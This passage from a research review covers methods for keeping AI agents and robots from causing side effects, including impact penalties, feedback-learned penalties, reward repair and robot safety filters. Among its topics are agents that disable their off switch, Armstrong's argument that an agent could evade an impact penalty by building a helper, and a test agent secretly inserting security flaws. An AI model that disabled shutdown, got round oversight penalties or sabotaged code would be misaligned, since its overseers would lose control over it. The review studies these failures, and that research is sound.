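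Staying on raises every auxiliary value, but the one-step comparison misses most of this gain. Suppose a robot will shut down in two steps unless it disables its off switch, and has a single auxiliary reward of 1 for every step it stays on, with $\gamma = 0.996$. Disabling the switch immediately has a value of $1/(1-0.996) = 250$. Doing nothing for one step has a value of 249, because the robot could still disable the switch at the next step. The difference is 1, whereas a comparison with shutdown would give 250. To detect the full effect, the agent needs the inaction rollouts described earlier. Lindner and colleagues point out that such rollouts are flawed because an agent that considers jumping has to assume it will do nothing afterwards, so it cannot plan its landing.

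In 2019 Turner and colleagues tested the penalty in five grid worlds. The possible side effects were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt and stopping a pallet on its way to somebody. Agents that used a perfect model to look nine steps ahead avoided all five. Agents that learned without a model failed only in the off-switch world. The auxiliary rewards assigned random numbers to states and contained no information about crates or people, but five such rewards were enough to prevent the side effect in the crate world. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an action that hampers one goal tends to hamper many.

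### One auxiliary reward for billions of states

Those worlds had dozens of states each, and SafeLife has billions. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step a cell comes to life, dies or stays as it is, depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Even simple patterns can develop chaotically. SafeLife adds an agent that walks through the grid and creates or destroys cells next to it. The eight cells around the agent don't change on their own, so the agent can disrupt a changing pattern just by walking past.

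Green patterns stand in for the vase. The task reward does not depend on them, and the researchers score side effects separately. They compare the green cells at the end of an episode with how those cells would have looked without the agent, and measure how far cells would have to move to turn one arrangement into the other. An agent that disturbs nothing scores zero, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4.

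In a world of this size, an agent would need far too much experience to learn action values for random numbers attached to states. Turner and colleagues therefore generated a single auxiliary reward from the agent's own observations:

1. For 100,000 steps, the agent acts at random and records what it observes.
2. An *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, trains on these recordings. It compresses each one to a single number, which becomes the auxiliary reward.
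3. Over the next million steps, another network learns the action values for this reward.
4. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trains on its task with the penalty, while $\lambda$ rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

Nobody labels anything as good or bad. The penalty's weight rises gradually because an agent penalised heavily before it has learned the task can avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

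Turner and colleagues compared this agent with four others. Two trained without a side-effect penalty, using the standard algorithms PPO and DQN. The third received a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. The fourth used a random weighted sum of a coarse version of the image in place of the autoencoder's number.

| Task | Reward, compared with PPO | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Agent penalised for changes from the start |
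|---|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells in marked areas | Higher | 28% | Few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

The second and third columns describe attainable utility preservation, and the last column compares it with the simpler penalty. In the third task, the agent using attainable utility preservation earned less reward than both agents without a penalty, and its episodes lasted about 780 steps on average, compared with 472 for PPO.

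The simpler penalty did well on side effects in the first three tasks partly because nothing there changed by itself, so the penalty closely matched the hidden score. In the last task, yellow cells kept appearing whatever the agent did, and the agent wandered erratically.

The penalty improved task performance in two of the four tasks, although Wainwright and Eckersley, who created SafeLife, had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce it. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have guided learning, since the agent learned faster than PPO once the penalty began. Such guidance could not help an agent that already had the best possible policy for its task.

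The 28% figure probably makes the method look better than it is. In separate runs with the same task and settings, the agent caused just over half of PPO's side effects while earning 98% of PPO's reward. Results varied with the randomly generated levels, and the main comparison used the same eight levels for training and testing. Side effects generally increased when agents trained on more levels. The method still caused fewer side effects than PPO at every number of levels, and one version did so without losing reward even when every episode used a new level.

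The penalty also does not protect the environment while the agent is learning. The agent spends its first 1.1 million steps exploring and learning auxiliary values without any penalty, and it can still make damaging mistakes later in training.

### How much depends on the auxiliary reward

With the random weighted sum as its auxiliary reward, the agent caused as many side effects as PPO in the red-cell task. Turner and colleagues saw only slight reductions over the first three tasks, but a 48% reduction in the last. The choice of auxiliary reward therefore matters a good deal, although neither reward contained any information about green cells.

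Adding auxiliary rewards didn't help either. In the 2019 grid worlds, using more of them had reduced side effects. In SafeLife, one auxiliary reward worked well but four or eight worked poorly, and Turner and colleagues couldn't explain why. They suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the value an agent can attain for nearly any goal, so one goal can be enough to detect the damage. They also found that agents had more trouble learning the values of rewards based on a longer latent vector, which would make the penalty less meaningful.

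It is hard to know what this implies for a robot. An autoencoder keeps whatever helps it reconstruct the image, so if it had to reduce a kitchen scene to a single number, that number would more likely track the lighting than a crack in a cup. A designer could choose auxiliary rewards that concern cups, but Lindner and colleagues object that this brings back the original problem of designing rewards that reflect what people value throughout the environment.

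Turner and colleagues suggested an easier source of auxiliary values in 2019. A robot that has learned to handle vases, clean floors and operate machines already has action values for those tasks. On a new job, it could use these as its auxiliary values and be penalised for anything that made vases, floors or machines harder to deal with. This suits a robot that learns many jobs, but it covers only harms that affect jobs the robot already knows.

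### Useful changes and sensitive worlds

A penalty on every change in ability also discourages good changes. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller discovers a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. People would want the controller to use it, but an impact penalty would discourage that. Lowering $\lambda$ would reduce the penalty for using the discovery, but also the penalty for harmful changes of similar size.

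Better predictions can make matters worse by giving an agent more reason to stay still. Where small movements have large consequences, almost every action departs from the baseline, and an agent with a powerful physics engine can foresee more of these consequences. Coarser descriptions of the world help somewhat, since a robot that ignores individual air currents won't count them as changes. However, the effects of small movements can grow until they show up in a coarse description too. Lindner and colleagues give the example of the weather, where moving about might change conditions in a way nobody minds or might cause a hurricane. As with the plant's toxic waste, the amount of change alone isn't enough to distinguish the harmless outcome from the harmful one.

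They suggest using a large penalty as a signal to ask the designer for feedback instead of subtracting it from the reward. This would help most when a valuable task requires a large change. The designer could allow the change once, without lowering $\lambda$ for everything else.

### Could a helper escape the penalty?

The penalty measures only what the agent itself could achieve. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Stuart Armstrong argues that an agent could get round such a penalty by building a second agent to act for it. For example, a cleaning robot could build a powerful helper that rearranges the whole house while opening or blocking doors to keep the robot's own action values where they would have been if the robot had done nothing. The penalty would then be close to zero. In an *Appendix* to the argument, Armstrong adds that a powerful helper would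 have many ways to hold the agent's expected rewards at the required level.

Comparing each action with doing nothing for one step makes this easier. Once the helper exists, it keeps working whether or not the robot acts, so its work appears on both sides of the comparison, and only the step in which the robot builds it can incur a substantial penalty. A designer might add an auxiliary reward so that this step incurs a large penalty. Armstrong, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, answers that it is not enough to show that building the helper incurs a penalty. The penalty must also be larger than what the agent would incur without a helper.

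A possible repair is to use the task reward itself as the auxiliary reward. To hide the robot's gain in ability, the helper would then have to limit how much task reward the robot could earn. That would also limit how much it did earn, defeating the purpose of building the helper. But this version protects other goals only if actions that damage them also change the robot's ability to do its task. The SafeLife results provide no evidence about the dispute, because an agent that edits neighbouring cells has no practical way to build a helper.

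### Tests in 2025 and 2026

A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test of attainable utility preservation on a physical robot. The closest experiment with large learned models used software agents. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the action values with scores that smaller language models assign to each proposed action. Their penalty adds up the differences between these scores and the scores of a designated safe action.

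They also adjust $\lambda$ while the agent works. After an action that causes harm $\ell$, between 0 and 1, the new weight is

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will accept and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.15$, an action with the maximum harm raises $\lambda$ by 0.085, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. In a text adventure whose creators had labelled unethical choices, these settings reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7%, while the reward stayed about the same.

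Safety reduced performance more in a programming test, where an agent had secret instructions to put a security flaw into its most thorough solution about half the time. Limiting flawed solutions to 5% of cases cut the share of problems solved from 29.0% to 14.3%. Always choosing the safe option would have solved 12.0%.

This removes some of the guesswork from choosing $\lambda$, but the weight rises only after harm has occurred, so a household robot would have to break things before it became careful. Overman and Bayati say that controlling a long-run rate is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. Their scores also needn't measure anyone's options, so the experiment provides little evidence for the original idea that an agent can avoid harm by preserving its ability to pursue arbitrary goals.

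Other recent work on language-model agents uses explicit rules. *RLVP* (2026) describes agents that lose reward for breaking rules, such as a requirement to check a precondition before acting. In simulated administration and customer-service tasks, violations fell almost to zero while task success stayed high. The designers knew the rules beforehand, whereas a general impact penalty is meant to remove the need for that knowledge.

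### Whose options count

Attainable utility preservation and relative reachability both protect the agent's own options. Amodei and colleagues had already described side effects as a stand-in for harm to others, and observed that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. A robot's options may be a poor guide to such harm. For example, a tall robot that stores the plates on a high shelf can still reach them, but its owner, who uses a wheelchair, cannot.

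Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give the agent an extra reward for the situation it leaves to others. When it finishes its task in state $s'$, it receives

$$\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s').$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward. Each $V$ is a guess about how much reward others could obtain from $s'$ onwards, and $P(V)$ is the probability that the guess is right. The *caring coefficients* $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the agent's own reward and the reward of others, respectively. Before the task ends, the agent receives only $\alpha_1 r_1$.

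In one experiment, two agents each had to build a box in a workshop that they could enter only with a shared key. Both worked at the same time, so the first agent received a share of the second agent's actual rewards instead of an estimate of its future. With $\alpha_1 = 1$, the results were:

| Weight on the second agent, $\alpha_2$ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
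|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Builds its box, then returns the key | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it becomes worthwhile once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. If the first agent lets the other go first, it loses 8 points and saves the other 8, which explains the second threshold. A penalty for losing its own options would not make the first agent return the key, because it can still enter the workshop while it holds the key.

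Too much consideration for one party can harm another. In a second example, an agent has to pass a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. With a weight of 1 on the owner, the agent takes a longer path. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to put up a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way round as well.

An agent's behaviour also depends on how its reward combines the interests of others. Suppose several agents want to play with a doll. If the first agent's reward depends on the average outcome for the others, it leaves the doll near most of them. If its reward depends on the outcome for the worst-off agent, it puts the doll closer to whoever is farthest away. If only losses compared with the starting state count, it leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would make things worse for one of the others.

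The conference version of the work (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) tests the case of the high shelf more directly, by placing agents with different abilities in a shared kitchen. It compares the proposed method, which considers what the other agent can do, with one based on Krakovna and colleagues' future tasks, in which the agent imagines doing the other agent's task itself. The two methods behaved identically when both agents had the same abilities, but when abilities differed, the proposed method was sometimes better at avoiding side effects. Like the future-tasks method, *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) has the agent imagine itself in another's place, in this case to estimate the other's reward, which helps only to the extent that the two want the same things.

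Planning methods can protect others' options without reward learning. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues define negative side effects by how they affect what other agents can do. In one example, a truck leaks oil on its way to a factory and blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The planner can count how many of the animals' possible goals each route makes unreachable, and add a few cleaning steps to reduce that number. The researchers wrote these worlds and the animals' goals by hand. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise point out in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) that a planner can avoid contaminating the ground only if its model represents contamination.

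Even an accurate model of what people can physically do would miss some harms. If a robot moves somebody's medicine to another drawer, the person can still reach it but no longer knows where it is. *Epistemic Side Effects*, by Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), studies such changes in what people know or believe. They extended an earlier method to avoid some of these changes in certain cases, but regard the general problem as open.

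Counting other people's interests can also give an agent a reason never to finish its task, because an agent that receives the extra term only on finishing can avoid a negative one by not finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot be the best policy if the task can be completed, every step is penalised and later penalties count in full. A larger difficulty is that people's gains and losses have no common scale, so the caring coefficients have to convert one person's inconvenience into another's. The experiments mostly assumed that the agent knew exactly what the others wanted. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues mention observation and crowdsourcing as possible sources of realistic estimates, but did not try to show how a robot could acquire them.

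## A box-pushing robot that learns from people which effects they mind

Penalties on lost options need no feedback from people, so they can't account for which changes people mind. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) let people tell the robot which changes they mind. Their main example is a simulated robot that pushes a box across a room. Its model includes everything it needs for the delivery, but not the fact that the box dirties the rug.

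The room is a grid of 15 × 15 squares. Every action takes one unit of time, and the robot tries to deliver the box as quickly as possible. Pushing the box over one kind of surface has a mild side effect, with a penalty of 5, and pushing it over another has a severe one, with a penalty of 10. The robot doesn't know either penalty at the start. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider only side effects that are unwelcome but not dangerous, appear immediately, occur every time the robot takes the same action in the same state, and don't prevent the delivery.

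### Task first, side effects second

The robot keeps its task reward and its side-effect penalty apart. It first finds the best value it can achieve on the task, $V_1^*$. It then looks for the policy with the lowest expected penalty among those that come close enough to this value:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t p(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_1^*(s_0) - V_1^{\pi}(s_0) \le \delta.$$

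Here $p(s,a)$ is the penalty the robot has learned for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $s_0$ is the starting state. The *slack* $\delta$ is how much task performance the robot may give up to reduce side effects.

Suppose the robot can choose among three routes, and ignore discounting for simplicity:

| Route | Steps | Rug squares crossed | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 20 | 3 | None |
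| Short detour | 22 | 1 | 10% |
| Long detour | 26 | 0 | 30% |

A slack of 15% allows 3 extra steps, so the robot may take up to 23. It chooses the short detour and dirties one square of rug. With less than 10% slack it would go straight across, and it would need 30% to keep the rug clean.

The alternative is to add the two objectives, as impact penalties do. If each rug square counts as $w$ steps, the routes total $20+3w$, $22+w$ and 26 steps, and the robot takes the short detour when $w$ is between 1 and 4. The owner has to decide how much delay a dirty patch of rug is worth in order to choose $w$, whereas choosing the slack only requires deciding how much delay is acceptable. Saisubramanian and colleagues prefer slack because delivery time and cleaning costs have different units, and because a weighted sum may not guarantee any level of task performance.

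However, slack does not account for how much a delay achieves. The robot would still dirty the rug if a clean route took 24 steps, one over the limit. With 30% slack, it would take four more steps to keep the last square clean, even if the owner hardly cared about that square. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses up the slack even for a minimal improvement.

The general planning method this work builds on enforces a rule stricter than the overall limit. It checks each action separately and allows only those that lose at most $(1-\gamma)\delta$ compared with the best one. Even if every action loses that much, the discounted losses add up to no more than $\delta$, so the limit holds. But at $\gamma = 0.95$, the value in the experiments, a slack of 3 steps allows each action to lose only 0.15 of a step. If the robot has to commit to the short detour at a single turning,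 it loses far more than that at once, so the rule forbids a detour that the overall limit would permit.

Once the robot knows which actions cause side effects, it can calculate the slack it needs to avoid them all. It removes those actions, plans again and compares the two plans, which in the example gives a slack of 26 − 20 = 6 steps. If no route remains, the side effects are unavoidable and the slack is infinite. For such rooms, Saisubramanian and colleagues set the slack at 15%, because the rooms with avoidable side effects had typically needed no more than that. This figure is therefore specific to their grids and doesn't measure how much delay a user would tolerate.

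### How much damage and delay people accept

In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) surveyed people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They analysed 180 valid responses about a household robot and 180 about a self-driving car.

| Side effect | Respondents willing to tolerate it |
|---|---|
| The robot sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor | 77% |
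| The car drives fast through potholes and gives a bumpy ride | 88% |
| The car brakes hard at stop signs | 57% |

The average tolerance was about 3.1 for the robot and 3.2 for the car, on a scale from 1 to 5. About half of the respondents in each group thought the side effects would not affect their trust in the system. Another 34% of the robot group and 43% of the car group said their trust might suffer if the side effects did not diminish over time.

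The survey also asked about delay. Saisubramanian (2021), in *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, a talk on this research, reports that people were generally willing to accept somewhat worse task performance, such as a longer route. They were more willing for the car, perhaps because human drivers also take detours to avoid rough roads. Saisubramanian doesn't give the length of the delay, so the result supports allowing some slack but not any particular amount. Respondents were also judging imagined situations, and someone who waits for the robot every day may be less patient.

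Because tolerance varies so much, a single factory setting would suit few people. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest showing the user the results of several slack values. For the room above, the owner could compare a delivery that takes 20 steps and dirties three squares with one that takes 26 and dirties none, without having to think in percentages.

### What each form of feedback reveals

The robot learns the penalty in three stages. It collects feedback, trains a model to predict the penalty for situations it hasn't seen, and plans again with these predictions. The people in the experiments were simulated, and the researchers compared several ways in which they could respond:

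| Feedback | What happens | What the robot records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact penalty | A person gives the penalty for an action picked at random | The penalty | Little, but people can rarely give such a number |
| Strict approval | A person rejects any randomly picked action that has a side effect | 10 if rejected, 0 if approved | The difference between mild and severe effects |
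| Lenient approval | A person rejects only actions with severe effects | 10 if rejected, 0 if approved | All mild effects |
| Correction | A person watches the robot and interrupts it with a better action | 10 for every action except the better one | Other harmless actions, and severity |
| Demonstration | A person performs the whole task | 10 wherever the robot's plan differs from the demonstration | Places the person never went, and severity |
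| Exploration | The robot tries actions in a simulator | The penalty the simulator returns | Places far from its usual route |

Corrections and demonstrations can teach the robot to avoid harmless actions. If a person happens to walk round the left side of a table, the robot concludes that going round the right side does damage. Exploration avoids this mistake and needs no supervision, but someone must already know that effects on the rug matter and build the penalty into the simulator first.

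The robot generalises using a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. In the box-pushing task, the forest receives only two facts about each state: whether the robot is pushing the box, and what kind of surface it is on. Feedback about one square of rug therefore applies to every other square of the same kind. This makes generalisation much easier than it would be in a home, where the robot would have to work out from camera images that a doormat and a silk carpet need different treatment.

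### The measured results

Corrections reduced the penalty with the least feedback, since each one shows the robot an acceptable action where it needs one. Learning from exact penalties or strict approval greatly reduced the penalty after 500 queries. Lenient approval worked less well because it gave the robot no information about mild effects. Demonstrations worked better than no feedback, but adding more did not always help because they contained too few examples of what to avoid.

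The researchers compared robots that explored by trying a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. All three learned to reduce side effects in a reasonable number of episodes, with similar results. They mostly visited states near their usual route, which was often sufficient because the robot does most of its work there.

Strict approval became less useful when every route had some side effect. Suppose, for example, that one route crosses two squares with severe effects, for a true penalty of 20, and an equally long route crosses three squares with mild effects, for a true penalty of 15. After strict approval, the robot assigns 10 to each of these squares, so it estimates the penalties at 20 and 30 and takes the first route, which is more damaging. Lenient approval would lead it to the right route here, but would also let it dirty a rug mildly when it could easily have gone round.

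Saisubramanian and colleagues also tried a penalty based on Krakovna and colleagues' approach, adapted to use what the robot had learned from exact-penalty queries. It performed poorly with this learned model of side effects but sometimes came close to the best possible result with a perfect model, so much of the difficulty seems to come from the learned model.

More slack generally reduced the side effects. The researchers varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the amount needed to avoid all side effects, and delivery times changed only slightly. Avoiding side effects therefore seems to add little delay on these grids, but that depends on their layout. In a corridor with a rug from wall to wall, no amount of slack would help.

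### Choosing where to ask and how

Corrections are informative but require someone to watch the robot, while approving an action takes only a moment. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let the robot choose which states to ask about and which form of feedback to request.

The robot first groups similar states, such as concrete, dry grass and grass with puddles. It then concentrates its questions on the groups where earlier answers contradicted its expectations. For each state it asked about, it calculates

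$$D_{KL}\big(p^t \,\|\, q^{t-1}\big),$$

where $p^t$ describes the side effects according to all the feedback up to round $t$, and $q^{t-1}$ is what the robot's model predicted before the latest answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far two probability distributions differ. Comparing the feedback with the updated model would show only how well the robot had absorbed the answers, and would hide where it had been wrong.

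The robot divides its questions among the groups in proportion to their average divergence, with at least one question per group. For example, if the averages for concrete, dry grass and puddles are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the robot assigns them 2, 6 and 12 of 20 questions.

It then chooses the form of feedback based on how informative that form has been, how likely the person is to provide it and how much effort it requires. A bonus of roughly $\sqrt{\log t / n_f}$, where $t$ is the round number and $n_f$ is the number of times the person has given that form, makes the robot more likely to try forms the person has rarely given. In round 10, a form given once gets a bonus of about 1.5, and one given five times gets about 0.7.

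The robot can learn from seven forms of feedback. Approval, corrections and demonstrations work much as before, except that the person demonstrates single actions instead of the whole task. In two more forms, the person approves or corrects and also says whether a side effect is mild or severe. The robot can also ask the person which of two actions is safer, or record where the person is looking and treat actions that lead there as acceptable.

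Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulated domains:

- In *Navigation*, a robot crosses a city, where it damages grass and does worse damage to grass with puddles.
- In *Vase*, breaking a vase on carpet is a mild side effect and breaking one on a hard floor is severe.
- In *Push*, a robot pushes a box through hazard zones, and can prevent the side effects by spending one action on wrapping the box.
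- In *Freeway*, an Atari game, a chicken crosses a road with ten moving cars. A collision counts as severe and sets the chicken back.

The adaptive method's penalties were similar to or lower than those of the alternatives, which included always requesting the form of feedback that took the person the least effort and always requesting the form they were most likely to give. No fixed sequence would have worked everywhere, because demonstrations were more useful before corrections in Push but after them in Vase.

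Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that the method does not affect task performance substantially, but their average task costs suggest otherwise:

| Agent | Navigation | Vase | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores side effects | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| Knows all side effects | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 |
| Learns by adaptive querying | 49.2 | 63.0 | 46.2 |

Compared with ignoring side effects, adaptive querying raised the cost by 36% in Navigation, 75% in Vase and 16% in Push. A 15% slack would have ruled out all three results, but this method has no slack because it adds the task reward and the learned penalty with equal weights. In Vase, the cost was even higher than with full knowledge, so the robot may have been avoiding harmless places. The task clearly benefited only in Freeway, because a chicken that avoids cars also gets across sooner.

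These experiments involved no physical robot. A formula generated the human responses in three of the domains, and Freeway used recordings of people playing the game. The method assumes that answers are immediate and accurate, and that the robot knows in advance how much effort each form of feedback takes and how likely people are to give it. Anand and Saisubramanian left user studies for later work.

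### Repairing a faulty reward

People can also compare two complete runs and say which they prefer. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such preferences to correct a reward that a designer has already written. The repaired reward is

$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s'),$$

where $r_{\text{proxy}}$ is the designer's reward and $g$ is a correction that a neural network learns. If the original reward is wrong about only a few things, learning the correction should take fewer comparisons than learning a whole reward from nothing.

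The method assumes that the probability of a person preferring run $A$ to run $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat{r}(A)-\hat{r}(B))}},$$

where $\hat{r}(A)$ is the total reward of run $A$. Take the robot that earns 44 points by breaking a vase and 42 by going round it. Under this reward, the probability that a person prefers the detour is only 12%. If people consistently choose the detour, the reward must be wrong. Subtracting 10 points for the breakage brings the first run down to 34 and raises the predicted probability to more than 99.9%.

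Adding 10 points to the detour would explain the preference equally well. The training objective favours the subtraction because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect faulty rewards to be too generous more often than too harsh. The objective also discourages corrections to runs that the original reward already ranked properly. The network needs more than one comparison to learn that the broken vase, rather than some other part of the route, was the reason for the preference.

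To find the mistakes, the method compares runs of the policy trained on the current reward with runs of a *reference policy*, which can be mediocre as long as it provides a useful contrast. After each round of preferences, the method corrects the reward and retrains the policy.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in four simulations, each with a reward known to produce bad behaviour. In one, self-driving cars rewarded for a high average speed blocked a slip road so that other vehicles couldn't join the motorway. In another, a reward that left out the political downsides of lockdowns led to strict restrictions even when few people were infected. The other two simulations involved setting insulin doses and watering tomatoes.

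By the end of training, the repaired rewards produced policies that matched or outperformed those of every competing method in all four simulations, and beat the reference policies. After only two corrections, the method was well ahead in three simulations and level with the best competitor in the traffic simulation. One competitor was a similar repair method by Cao and colleagues, who had reported benefits for robotic manipulation.

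The evidence is limited because the averages come from three training runs per method and a program generated the preferences from the true reward. In the insulin simulation, performance eventually fell when the policy trained on the repaired reward for longer than it had during the correction, so the reward still had faults the policy could exploit. Combining the correction with the task reward also gives up the advantage of slack, which limits how much task performance the robot may lose.

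### What feedback cannot teach

When a robot learns from corrections, it treats every action the person allows as acceptable and records a penalty of zero. If the person doesn't notice a side effect, the robot can wrongly learn that it is acceptable instead of remaining uncertain. Saisubramanian (2024), in *User-Aligned Assessment of Agent Learning and Operation for Reliable Autonomy*, gives the example of a cleaning robot that sprays water on power sockets while an evaluation checks only how clean the floor is. If the person supervising the robot also looks only at the floor, the robot will learn that spraying the sockets is fine.

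Delayed effects lead the robot to penalize the wrong action. Suppose it drives through spilled juice at the door and marks the rug ten steps later. If a person interrupts it on the rug, it learns to avoid rugs even when its wheels are dry. The box-pushing method must assign each penalty to a single state and action and add up the penalties along the route, so it can't represent a rug that survives one crossing but wears out after a hundred. Saisubramanian describes later work that represents such effects with a *finite-state machine*, a small memory that switches between conditions such as "wheels dry" and "wheels wet". The robot can then learn a separate penalty for each condition, if the feedback is enough to identify them.

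The robot may also lack the information it needs to tell harmful situations from harmless ones. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this by removing the surface type from the robot's description of each state, and the robot got worse at avoiding side effects. It could no longer distinguish pushing the box over the rug from pushing it over bare floor, so the feedback seemed contradictory. If a third of the pushes in its data carry a penalty of 10 and the rest carry none, its best prediction for every push is the average, about 3.3. Because the predicted penalty is the same on every square, the robot has no reason to go round the rug.

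Even with the right information, a robot can learn the wrong rule. If every rug in its training data is red, a rule to avoid red surfaces fits the feedback but fails on a blue rug. Saisubramanian describes a method that explains the learned reward to a human tester during training, so that the tester can catch such mistakes before the robot starts work.

When the robot can't learn to avoid a side effect, a person can sometimes change the room instead. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested this with 24 possible changes, such as moving a vase or covering the rug with a protective sheet. Their algorithm looks for the change that reduces the penalty most, after subtracting points for making the change. Suppose the robot dirties three squares of a six-square rug, at a penalty of 5 points each. With the values from their experiment, removing the rug would subtract 2.4 points and covering it would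 subtract 1.2, so the sheet is the better choice.

In the box-pushing task, the algorithm found a change to the room that prevented the side effects without altering the robot's route, after observing at most five runs. This worked even in rooms where no route avoided the side effects. In the survey, 74% of respondents were willing to put down a protective sheet for a household robot, and 64% of those would pay $10 for it. Someone still has to notice the side effect first, such as a dirty rug, and a permanent change to the room can interfere with the robot's other tasks.

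## Changing a robot's path in real time around fragile objects

A designer can also correct the robot's motion while it works, without changing the learned policy. The robot then needs a way to tell which nearby objects are worth protecting. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang et al., 2024) gets this information from a language model. As a robot arm carries something like a cup of water or a lit candle across a table, a safety filter alters the arm's motion wherever the object it is carrying could do damage. In Kara's doctoral dissertation, *Decision-Making and Risk-Aware Navigation in Mobile Robotics* (2025), a simulated mobile robot predicts how much damage a collision with an obstacle would do and decides whether to go around it.

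Safety filters for robots often prevent only collisions. Such a filter would stop a robot from hitting a laptop with a cup of water but would let it carry the cup over the laptop.

### From camera image to motor command

Brunke and colleagues use an arm with seven joints. The system turns camera images into motor commands in five steps:

1. A depth camera takes 50 to 200 images of the scene from different positions. The images record distances as well as colours, so the system can combine them into a three-dimensional cloud of points.
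2. One neural network outlines the objects in each image. Another, CLIP, represents images and words as comparable lists of numbers, and the system gives each object the category name that matches it best.
3. A language model, GPT-4o, receives a short description of the scene, the name of the object in the gripper and the name of one object on the table. It then proposes constraints for that pair.
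4. For each constraint on position, the system fits a smooth closed surface around the region that the gripper must not enter. For "above the laptop", it copies the laptop's points, places the copies higher than the arm can reach and fits a surface around both sets. This produces a column rising from the laptop.
5. A person or a learned policy proposes a velocity for the gripper, which the system converts into joint velocities. The filter, running 45 times a second, replaces these with the closest velocities that satisfy the constraints.

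The language model answers three kinds of question:

| Constraint | Question | Answer for a cup of water near a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Is it unsafe to hold the object above, under or around the other one? (There are 12 such relations.) | Unsafe above |
| Behavioural | Does the arm need extra caution near the other object? | Yes |
| Pose | May the gripper rotate freely? | No |

If the arm is carrying a dry sponge, it may pass over the laptop and turn freely. The filter also prevents the arm from hitting objects or itself and from moving beyond its joints' limits.

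### How a control barrier function limits speed

The filter relies on a *control barrier function* $h$, which measures how far the robot is from an unsafe region. It is positive outside the region, zero on the boundary and negative inside. In its simplest form, the filter solves

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u} \|u - u_{\text{cmd}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h} \ge -\alpha h.$$

Here $u_{\text{cmd}}$ is the intended action, $u^*$ is the action the robot takes, $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a rate constant. The filter selects the action closest to the intended one that keeps the robot from approaching the boundary too fast. The allowed approach speed decreases as the robot gets closer.

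Let $h$ be the distance to the boundary in metres, and let $\alpha$ be 2 per second. At 0.10 m, the gripper may approach at no more than 2 × 0.10 = 0.2 m/s, so the filter cuts an intended speed of 0.5 m/s to 0.2 m/s. At 0.25 m, the limit is 0.5 m/s, so the filter leaves the intended speed unchanged. If the policy keeps steering at the boundary from 0.10 m away, the remaining distance after $t$ seconds is $0.10\,e^{-2t}$ metres. The gripper is 1.4 cm from the boundary after one second and about 2 mm from it after two, but never reaches it.

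The limit applies only to motion towards the boundary. If the gripper is moving at 0.3 m/s towards the boundary and 0.4 m/s along it, the filter reduces the speed towards the boundary to 0.2 m/s and doesn't change the speed along it. The cup then moves along the edge of the forbidden column and may get round it.

Brunke and colleagues calculate $h$ from the fitted surface instead of using the distance directly. In the simplest case the surface is an ellipsoid, and

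$$h = \left(\frac{x}{a}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{y}{b}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{z}{c}\right)^2 - 1,$$

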